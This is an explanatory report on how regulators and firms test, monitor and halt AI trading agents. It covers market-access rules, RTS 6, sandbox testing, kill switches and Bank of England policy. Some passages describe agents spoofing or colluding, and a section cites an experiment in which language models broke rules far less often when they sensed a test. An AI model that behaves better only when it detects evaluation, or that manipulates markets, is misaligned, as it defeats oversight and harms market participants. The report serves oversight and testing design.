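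Knight had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks used test data to quote prices in the live market and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that desk's system but did not ask whether its other systems could send bad orders. A firm that catches its agent spoofing could make the same mistake by blocking only the sequence of orders it noticed.

### American rules

The SEC already had a rule against this kind of failure. Its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011), requires brokers with access to an exchange to have controls that reject certain orders before they reach the exchange, including orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Knight paid $12 million to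 settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

The rule also covers brokers that let customers trade through their market access, and it requires them to keep direct and exclusive control of the financial limits. A customer's agent therefore can't switch the limits off.

Limits on individual orders do little to stop a harmful strategy. An agent that spoofs with 1,000-share orders could pass every check on price and size. The market access rule requires controls designed to ensure compliance with all regulatory requirements, and *Market Access Rule*, a guidance page from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, mentions reviews for potentially manipulative trading patterns. But the rule does not specifically require firms to test a strategy in a simulated market.

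FINRA treats periodic tests of the controls as the basis for the chief executive's certificate. Knight's case shows that the signature alone guarantees little. Its chief executive signed the 2012 certificate without noticing that it mistakenly stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certificates with a similar mistake.

### European rules

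The EU regulates algorithmic trading through Article 17 of its markets directive, MiFID II. The detailed rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, which Britain carried into its own law when it left the EU.

Before launch, a firm must test the algorithm in an environment separate from its live systems. The tests should ensure that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. A person chosen by senior management must approve the launch, and the firm must set limits on the algorithm's orders, its positions and the number of assets and exchanges it trades on.

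Once trading starts, software must block orders with an unusual price, value or size and cap the number of messages sent to an exchange. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. The trader in charge and an independent risk team must both monitor the trading, with alerts that arrive within five seconds. Knight averaged about 7,400 trades and $12 million of new positions every five seconds, so alerts cannot replace automatic limits. Alerts about possible manipulation can wait until the next trading day.

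RTS 6 also requires a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's waiting orders, but the switch can't undo completed trades. If Knight had stopped its router after ten minutes, it would still have held about $1.5 billion of unwanted positions, and closing them all at once would have moved prices further. Firms therefore also need a plan for managing the positions that remain after an agent is stopped.

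Every year, the firm must validate its algorithms and test its systems at twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. This test can show whether the systems can handle that load, but not whether a learning agent would sell heavily in a crash.

ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026) clarified how these rules apply. It recommends that firms consider retesting an algorithm after retraining any machine-learning component. It also distinguishes warnings that a trader may dismiss from "hard blocks", which traders must not be able to override or avoid by splitting an order. A firm that requires a person to approve each order is still engaged in algorithmic trading if software chose the price, quantity or timing.

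ESMA notes that the EU's AI Act does not currently classify AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk, though the EU reviews its list of high-risk uses every year. The most recent international guidance, from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, is more general. The FSB consulted in June on 12 practices for using AI. Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) lists topics such as model selection, explainability, performance and human oversight. The FSB published its final report in October, but its guidance has no legal force, so the binding duties for trading agents are still mainly those written for ordinary algorithms.

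### What learning changes

Approval normally applies to a particular version of the software, but an agent that keeps learning may change after every trade. Suppose a firm retrains its agent weekly and retests it only if its average order is more than 10% larger than the week before. If each retraining increases the average order by 2%, the firm never retests, even though orders are 10% larger after five weeks and 2.8 times as large after a year. ESMA warns about small changes adding up in this way. The firm can avoid the problem by comparing each version with the last one it tested instead of the previous week's.

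The simplest safeguard is to trade with a frozen version of the agent while a copy learns elsewhere, and to replace the frozen version only after new tests. A frozen agent adapts more slowly when the market changes, but fast adaptation risks what Hall describes as catastrophic forgetting, where new training overwrites what an agent learned earlier.

An agent can change even when its language model is frozen, because its trades also depend on its prompt and stored notes. One of Barton and colleagues' agents was still following a strategy weeks after it was deleted. An outside developer that runs the model may also update it without the trading firm's approval. ESMA holds that a firm remains fully responsible for algorithms it buys or outsources, and must be able to suspend them without the supplier's consent. The firm's contract with the supplier should probably also require notice of model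 updates.

Even a frozen agent can start behaving differently when its rivals change, which is why Goldstein argues against analysing each algorithm in isolation. If a competitor retrains its agent, the firm's own change records will show nothing unusual.

It can also be hard to find out why an agent made a trade. ESMA expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects an algorithm's decisions. Hall warns that one simplified explanation can fit several subtly different models, and believes a manager who chooses a complex model is responsible for whatever the explanation leaves out. A less risky option is to use neural networks to find trading signals and put those into ordinary code. That makes the strategy easier to check, but the firm gives up any benefit from letting the agent choose its own trades.

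### Testing an agent among other agents

Hall recommends testing trading agents in "sandbox" markets that contain other agents. Unlike a replay of old prices, a sandbox can show how others respond to the agent's orders. It could include market makers, trend-followers, traders who read the order book, rival learning agents and copies of the agent itself.

The firm can then change one group at a time. Suppose an agent makes $10,000 a day in the sandbox, but only $1,500 when the other traders ignore waiting orders. Most of its profit depends on how others react to its orders, so someone should examine the orders it cancels. The drop in profit wouldn't prove spoofing, because honest quotes also influence other traders. Adding copies of the agent can show whether their combined orders push prices too far, and forcing one agent to trade more aggressively can show whether its rivals punish it.

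Hall also wants stress tests to check whether agents benefit from instability. An agent that has learned to profit from crashes might make them worse, yet trade normally on ordinary days. If the harmful behaviour appears on one day in 1,000, a test of 250 random days has only a 22% chance of including it, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 days. Hall therefore recommends adversarial tests, which search for conditions that cause trouble. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to see can make image-recognition software mistake a panda for a gibbon. A similar test for a trading agent would search for tiny price changes that switch its decision from buying to selling.

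The main weakness of these tests is that the firm doesn't know what its competitors' agents are like. An agent that behaves well among one set of simulated rivals may behave badly among others, so the firm should test it against several sets. The firm should also turn off learning during the tests, or the agent may learn to exploit the simulated traders and use those strategies in the real market.

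### From a small trial to full size

No regulator has published a standard launch plan for a learning agent. The example plan below combines the duties in RTS 6 with the tests above for an imaginary agent that makes a market in one share.

| Stage | Where its orders go | Largest position | Condition for moving on |
|:---|:---|---:|:---|
| Simulation | A sandbox with other agents | No real money | No unexplained losses or rule breaches |
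| Shadow trading | A log, using live market data | No real money | Its choices resemble those in the simulation |
| Trial | The exchange | $50,000 | Trading costs are close to the simulated costs |
| Expansion | The exchange | $500,000 | Costs rise no faster than expected |
| Full size | The exchange | $5 million | Not applicable; yearly review and retests after changes |

A named manager approves each stage for one frozen version of the agent, including its prompt, memory and limits. A sudden 10% fall would cost the firm at most $5,000 at the trial stage and $500,000 at full size.

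The position limit has to count waiting orders, which Knight's limits did not. Suppose the agent owns $40,000 of shares and has five buy orders waiting, each for $10,000. If only one trades, the agent stays within its $50,000 limit, but if all five trade, it will hold $90,000.

If something goes wrong, the firm may want to return to an earlier version of the agent. Knight's staff did this before they had found the cause, which made the problem worse. It is safer to stop the agent first and let a person or a simple program manage its position. The earlier version may be unsuitable because it learned in a different market and may never have held such a large position. The firm should test it again with the current position and prices before letting it trade.

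RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to identify the algorithm and the trader or client behind each order, and to record who made and approved each material change. For a learning agent, a useful log would also include the agent's version, the information it received, its estimated value for each possible action, and whether the action it took was a random experiment. Investigators could then rerun the decision, changing one input at a time, to see what caused it.

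For a language-model agent, the log should include the full prompt, the notes it retrieved and the results from any tools it used. Even with these records, running the decision again may give a different answer, and the developer may have withdrawn that version of the model. The agent's written explanation is also worth keeping, but only as a clue to why it acted. Separate software should keep the log so that the agent can't edit it.

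### What people can realistically approve

An agent that sends one order a second will send 23,400 in a normal New York trading day. A person who spends ten seconds on each order could check only a tenth of them, even without a break. Checking them all would take ten people, and prices could change while the agent waited for approval. If an agent only rebalances a pension portfolio once a month, a person can easily approve each order.

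A person approving orders one by one would miss spoofing, even with unlimited time, because it is visible only in a sequence of orders. Someone has to review the whole sequence, and preferably also what the agent did in similar situations on other days.

People are more useful for approving new versions, larger limits and unusual trades, while software enforces the limits between those decisions. Under RTS 6, for example, a firm may send an order that its controls have blocked only in exceptional circumstances, and only after the risk team has checked it and a designated person has authorised it.

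What the agent does when nobody responds also matters. Knight's router kept trading while staff looked for the fault. If software stops the agent at a limit and a person has to approve the restart, a slow response means missed trades rather than a growing loss. But stopping also causes problems, especially for a market maker whose customers rely on its quotes. If the limit is so tight that the agent stops 20 times a day for harmless reasons, staff will probably start approving restarts without checking why it stopped.

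### Will the agent behave the same way outside the test?

Goldstein considers simulated results credible because algorithms do not distinguish a laboratory from a real market. This argument is convincing for the Q-learning agents in the collusion experiments, because their tables contain entries for prices and asset values but nothing that represents being tested. These agents therefore cannot behave well only during a test.

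An agent can behave differently outside a test even if it doesn't recognise the test. If daily price moves in a simulator never exceed 3%, a Q-learner's entries for a 6% move may still be close to their starting values. On the first day with such a move, the agent will rely on entries that its training never corrected.

Some language models respond to signs that they are being tested. In peralice's experiment, mentioning a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of forbidden shortcuts from 34% to 7%, though not every model reacts this strongly. Suppose a trading model broke its rules at the same rates and a firm ran 20 tests. The chance of seeing no breaches would be about 1 in 4,000 if the model didn't recognise the tests, but about 1 in 4 if it did. A clean result from a model that recognised the tests would therefore be much weaker evidence of how it would trade with real money.

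To measure whether an agent behaves differently when it detects a test, a firm can run the same scenario with and without signs of testing. It can also make the test more realistic. In shadow trading, the agent receives live market data, but it may detect that its orders are never executed. A small trial with real money removes that clue, although a strategy that needs a large position may not appear until the firm raises the agent's position limits.

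The firm should keep comparing the agent's behaviour with its test results as it raises the agent's limits. If the agent cancelled 40% of its orders in the sandbox but cancels 70% in the market, it may have recognised the sandbox as a test, or real traders may simply behave differently from the simulated ones. Either way, the test results no longer describe the agent's behaviour, so the firm should lower the limits while it investigates.

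## What can authorities see and stop across a whole market?

A firm can test and stop its own agents, but it can't see what its rivals' agents hold or are about to sell. Regulators and exchanges can see much more through detailed records of orders and trades, and exchanges can pause trading for everyone. But the records rarely show what kind of software chose a trade or what its owner asked it to do, and large price moves trigger the pauses, whatever the cause.

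### What the records leave out

After the 2010 flash crash, the SEC ordered American exchanges and brokers to build the Consolidated Audit Trail. This database follows orders in US-listed shares and options from when they arrive until they trade or are cancelled, and links each order to the customer behind it. It doesn't cover futures, where the 2010 crash began.

In the EU, firms' trade reports identify the person or algorithm that made the investment decision and the one that executed the trade. Each firm chooses its own identifiers for its algorithms. If algorithms A17, M4 and 0093 at three firms all sell the same share in the same minute, the regulator can't tell from the reports whether they run on the same language model, have similar prompts or follow fixed rules.

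EU law allows national authorities to demand a description of a firm's algorithmic strategies and the limits on them. A firm that uses a learning agent can supply the objective, the training method and the test results, but it may not know the agent's strategy. In 2015, the CFTC proposed that automated futures traders keep their source code available for inspection without a subpoena. Firms objected that this endangered their trade secrets, and the CFTC dropped the plan in 2020. Even with access to the source code, regulators would learn little about a learning agent's strategy, because the code describes how the agent learns and the strategy is in the numbers it has learned.

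Surveys fill some of the gap. In October, the Bank of England and Britain's conduct regulator, the FCA, published results from financial firms of all kinds. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), 80% of those answering the full survey used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures don't show how many of the agents trade, and the survey takes place only every two years. Breeden said in June that the length of software task AI can complete was doubling about every four months by 2024. At that rate, that length would grow 64-fold between surveys.

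### Looking for herding and collusion

Authorities can easily see from order records that traders acted alike. If 20 firms trade a share on a given day and each is equally likely to be a net buyer or a net seller, the chance that at least 15 are on the same side is about 4%. But an authority that checks 3,000 shares a day would find about 124 such cases by luck alone, so it has to look for groups of firms that repeatedly trade on the same side.

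Even a persistent pattern of similar trades doesn't reveal its cause. The firms may use the same model, read the same news or have similar limits on losses, and each cause needs a different remedy. Firms could cheaply add the underlying model and its version to their trade reports. An authority could then check whether firms using one model sold while others with similar holdings did not. This check would be less useful for agents whose trades depend more on their prompts than on their model. Retail brokers could also easily mark agents' orders when each agent trades from a separate account, as at Robinhood.

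An authority has an advantage over the traders in observing collusion. In Kyle's market, when a trader breaks from a cartel by placing a larger order, its rival can barely detect it. An authority with account-level records could see both the larger order and what the rival did next.

An authority would still struggle to interpret deviations in trading records. A larger order might reflect better news about the asset, and a rival might react to the same news. If collusion is stable, there may be no deviations to study. Tran and Yu avoided these problems by copying the whole market and forcing one agent to deviate. An authority could do something similar with copies of the firms' agents, including their memories and settings, if it had the power to demand them. It would then use trading records mainly to choose which agents to test.

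### How circuit breakers work

Circuit breakers pause trading when prices move too far. In the United States, one set covers the whole stock market and depends on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|:---|:---|:---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

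During the flash crash, the S&P 500 was down more than 8% at its lowest point. That would trigger the market-wide circuit breaker under today's thresholds, but it didn't then because the rules required a 10% fall in the Dow, which fell slightly less than that.

A second set, called limit up-limit down, applies to individual shares. Shares in most large companies can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. For most smaller companies the limit is 10%, and it is wider for very cheap shares and for some shares near the close. If the market for a share stays stuck at a limit for 15 seconds, trading in it pauses for five minutes. These limits would have blocked most of the extreme trades in individual shares during the flash crash.

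### Do halts calm markets?

A halt gives people time to find errors, raise cash and decide whether the new price is a bargain. But traders who expect one may hurry to sell before it starts. For example, a fund that has to sell $100 million of shares today might see a 50% chance of a halt, after which prices would be 3% lower. Waiting then costs an expected $1.5 million, so the fund should sell immediately if the extra price impact costs less than that. Its sales make a halt more likely and give the next fund a stronger reason to sell, which economists call the magnet effect.

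China provides the best-known example. In January 2016, it introduced a circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes when its main index of large companies fell 5%, and closed the market for the day at 7%. Both thresholds were hit on the first trading day. On the fourth, the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening, and the authorities then suspended the scheme. The thresholds were so close together that traders returning from the first halt had a strong reason to sell before the second. Chinese shares were already falling for other reasons, though, so the circuit breaker wasn't the only cause.

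American experience has been better. Falls in the S&P 500 triggered the market-wide halt on four days in March 2020, each time at the 7% threshold. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded that the halts had calmed trading and caused no harm. But the group was partly judging its own members' system, and nobody can know how those days would have gone without halts. The index closed more than 7% down on three of the four days, so a halt doesn't stop a fall that has a real cause.

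Pausing only part of a market can create problems. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times. Traders who normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds could no longer work out that value or trade both the fund and those shares, and some funds fell much further than the shares they held.

Learning agents make past evidence less useful. An agent trained only on American data from 2021 to 2024 would have no examples of a market-wide halt. A language model's training data probably included descriptions of the thresholds, and the model may sell before the market reaches them. If many agents reason the same way, the magnet effect could be stronger than it was among people in 2020. A simulation could test this by moving the threshold and checking whether the selling moves with it.

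### A kill switch for faulty AI

In the June speech, Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails, like circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. She did not say who would operate such a switch, what would trigger it, or whether it would stop all traders or only AI agents.

Halting trading for everyone would extend the circuit breaker, and it wouldn't require anyone to identify the faulty agents. It would be a bigger change in Britain than in the United States, because London's exchanges pause individual shares and have no equivalent of the American index halt. Halting government bond trading would be harder still, because dealers and investors arrange many of those trades directly with one another.

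Stopping only the agents would let human traders keep trading, but it could remove many of the market's buyers. Suppose ten market makers, six of them AI agents, each offer to buy 100 shares at every price from $9.99 down. A fund wants to sell 3,000 shares.

| | Shares wanted at each price | Fund's last sale | Cost compared with $10.00 |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| All ten market makers active | 1,000 | $9.97 | $60 |
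| Six agents switched off | 400 | $9.92 | $128 |

The switch more than doubles the cost of selling, even before the remaining market makers react. They would probably offer less too, because they would know something had gone wrong.

The switch could also leave agents with half-finished hedges. Say an agent has bought $10 million of shares and is selling index futures to protect itself against a fall. If the switch stops the agent after it has sold $4 million of futures, the other $6 million of shares is unprotected, and a 5% fall costs its owner $300,000. If 100 agents are in that position, their owners together have $600 million of futures to sell as soon as they can.

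Letting agents place only orders that reduce their positions would block much of the buying that might end a fall in prices. Agents that owned shares could sell but not buy more, and agents with no position couldn't buy at all. A slower restart might work better. Exchanges often reopen a paused share with an auction, which collects orders for several minutes and then fills as many as possible at a single price. They could use the same method here and readmit agents in groups.

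Choosing the signal is at least as hard. If AI faults threatened the market on one trading day in 1,000, a detector that caught 90% of those days and wrongly reacted on 1% of ordinary ones would produce about 11 false alarms for every real fault it caught. Each false alarm could cause the losses just described, and someone who had bet on falling prices might try to trigger one deliberately.

The switch might also have the wrong trigger. According to Business Quarter, the Bank recognised in its November assessment that agents could put pressure on markets even if each one worked as intended. For example, many similar agents can together push a price past an asset's value even if none is faulty. A trigger based on faults might miss that case, which a trigger based on prices would cover.

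The Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which watches for risks to the whole financial system, normally meets a few times a year, while a crash can get much worse within seconds. The FPC could approve in advance the rules for triggering a market-wide switch, but software or exchange staff would have to apply them. European exchanges must already be able to cancel a member's waiting orders, so the switch could partly consist of coordinating those controls.

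An AI developer could stop every agent that runs on its model by cutting off access. That would also stop agents that were behaving well and disable the model's other uses, including at hospitals. A technical failure at the developer could have the same effect, so trading firms should plan for their agents to stop suddenly even if no authority ever builds a kill switch.

### Project Logos

Authorities can first test some of these ideas in a simulated market. In June, the Bank of England began a project to do this with Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the partners will put language-model agents in charge of portfolios and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. The partners want to learn how the agents interpret information, allocate money and respond to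 constraints, and what makes their decisions more or less alike.

According to a poster for the project, also titled *Project Logos*, the partners will also examine whether agents amplify market moves under stress and explore interventions that might change the agents' behavior. The partners plan to produce a working prototype and a report. BIS lists the project as ongoing and has published no results.

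The comparison with rule-based managers is useful because a simulated crash alone wouldn't show that language models caused it. If researchers run the same shock twice and change only the type of manager, they can more easily attribute the difference in selling to that change. Portfolio managers usually adjust their holdings over days or weeks, though, so researchers may learn little about market makers that stop trading within seconds. The results will also depend on the simulated holdings, as in Ross and colleagues' experiments. Central banks could make Logos more realistic by using what they know about real funds' holdings and borrowing.

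The Bank has also run stress exercises in rounds, in which firms learn how others responded to a shock and then respond again. Breeden thinks AI makes such work more important and should change how the Bank does it. Firms could submit copies of their actual agents, which would let the Bank observe how the agents respond to one another instead of relying on what firms' staff expect them to do.

### How the Bank's view has changed

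On 15 October 2025, Jonathan Hall, the FPC member who had suggested training agents on market rule books, gave evidence to Parliament's Treasury Committee. He said that AI in financial markets posed no systemic risk at present, though herding was a possible one, as the journalist Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He said the job was to monitor AI's use and respond if needed, and that the Bank would tend to raise any problem with the firms first and then with regulators. That approach suits a risk that builds over months but would be too slow for a crash.

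The committee's report in January 2026 accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach and recommended AI-specific stress tests. Breeden rejected the criticism on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), listing guidance on model risk, roundtables with firms, scenario analysis and simulations of herding. She defended applying the same rules to every technology, but left open whether more guardrails might be needed. The FPC most recently judged that firms had not adopted agents in ways that created systemic risk, but that the danger could grow quickly. Meg Hillier, who chairs the committee, was pleased that the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent" and directed most of her criticism at the Treasury, according to *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026).

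By 30 June, Breeden was more doubtful about existing rules, saying in a speech that the frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a human could not realistically check every action. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, called this a potential shift after years of insisting that existing frameworks were enough. "Potential" is the right word, because Breeden said only that more sophisticated governance "may be needed" and proposed no rule.

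Hall then gave a speech called "Principals and Agents", dated 11 November in the Bank of England's *Speeches* feed. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported Hall's warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them. According to Business Quarter, the FPC still considered agents to be in limited use in systemically important functions, but wanted safeguards to develop as agents gained authority.

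The Bank's view of current use has hardly changed in a year. It found no systemic risk in October 2025 and limited use of agents in important functions in November 2026. But its confidence that existing rules will cope as that use grows has changed. Hall's two statements are compatible, since the first was about the present and the second about what could happen.

### Other jurisdictions

No major jurisdiction has a full set of rules for trading agents, and authorities differ in how much information they ask for before trading starts.

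| | Rules that apply to trading agents | What a firm must disclose about its strategy | Halts |
|:---|:---|:---|:---|
| European Union | Rules for all algorithmic trading | A description, if the regulator asks | Exchanges pause individual assets |
| United States | Controls on brokers' market access | No general duty to describe it in advance | Whole market and individual shares |
| China | Rules for all programmed trading | Its type and main content, before trading | Daily price limits on individual shares |

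The EU's AI Act places strict duties on high-risk uses of AI. In finance, these include assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life or health insurance, but not trading. The list focuses on harm to individuals' safety and rights, which is easier to see in a refused loan than in a market crash. Adding trading to the list would add documentation and human oversight duties, many of which would overlap with existing trading rules. These duties wouldn't by themselves help anyone detect that many compliant agents were about to sell at the same time.

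In the United States, regulators rely mostly on general rules against manipulation and on the controls that brokers must apply to orders. The Warner and Kennedy bill would add rules specifically for AI.

China's securities regulator, the CSRC, asks for the most information. Since October 2024, anyone who trades shares by program has had to report the source of their money, their maximum order rate, the main content of their strategy, and the name, version and developer of their software. High-frequency traders have to supply more, including test reports and plans for failures. These reports would help an authority find firms that use the same software, but they are less suited to learning agents, because a firm can't report a strategy its agent hasn't learned yet, and a description filed last month may already be wrong.

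### Do technology-neutral rules suffice?

Rules that apply to any type of technology have advantages. A cap on positions works the same way for an old program and a learning agent. The flash crash involved ordinary programs, so a rule written only for AI would not have covered it. Any legal definition of AI may also be out of date within a few years, and firms would have a reason to design their software to fall just outside it.

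Breeden's April letter adds that the industry welcomed the Bank's approach, and that many respondents to a 2022 consultation saw no regulatory barriers to adopting AI safely. This is weaker support because firms prefer flexible rules, and a rule can let firms adopt AI without protecting the market from it.

The case for a new approach is based on what the existing rules assume. Some assume that a person can review what software does, or that someone intended the result. Most also apply to each firm separately. If 20 firms each pass every test and their agents then all sell at the same time, no firm has necessarily broken a rule, and no one was responsible for testing how the agents behave together.

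Financial regulators also don't generally supervise the companies that develop the models. In Britain, the Treasury can designate suppliers as "critical third parties" if their failure could threaten the financial system, but it had designated none by December 2025. According to Bruce, a Treasury minister in April expected the first decisions within the year. Designation would help authorities prepare for an outage at a major AI provider, but it is aimed at service failures, and a model can lead its users to make the same trade even when it is working properly.

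Authorities could close many of these gaps without defining AI. They could require firms to identify the outside software behind any automated decision, run stress exercises that combine many firms' systems, and demand copies of any trading system they need to test. China's reporting rules already apply to all programmed trading, which shows that a technology-neutral rule can be strict. But a kill switch for AI alone would require a definition of AI and an up-to-date list of the agents that meet it.
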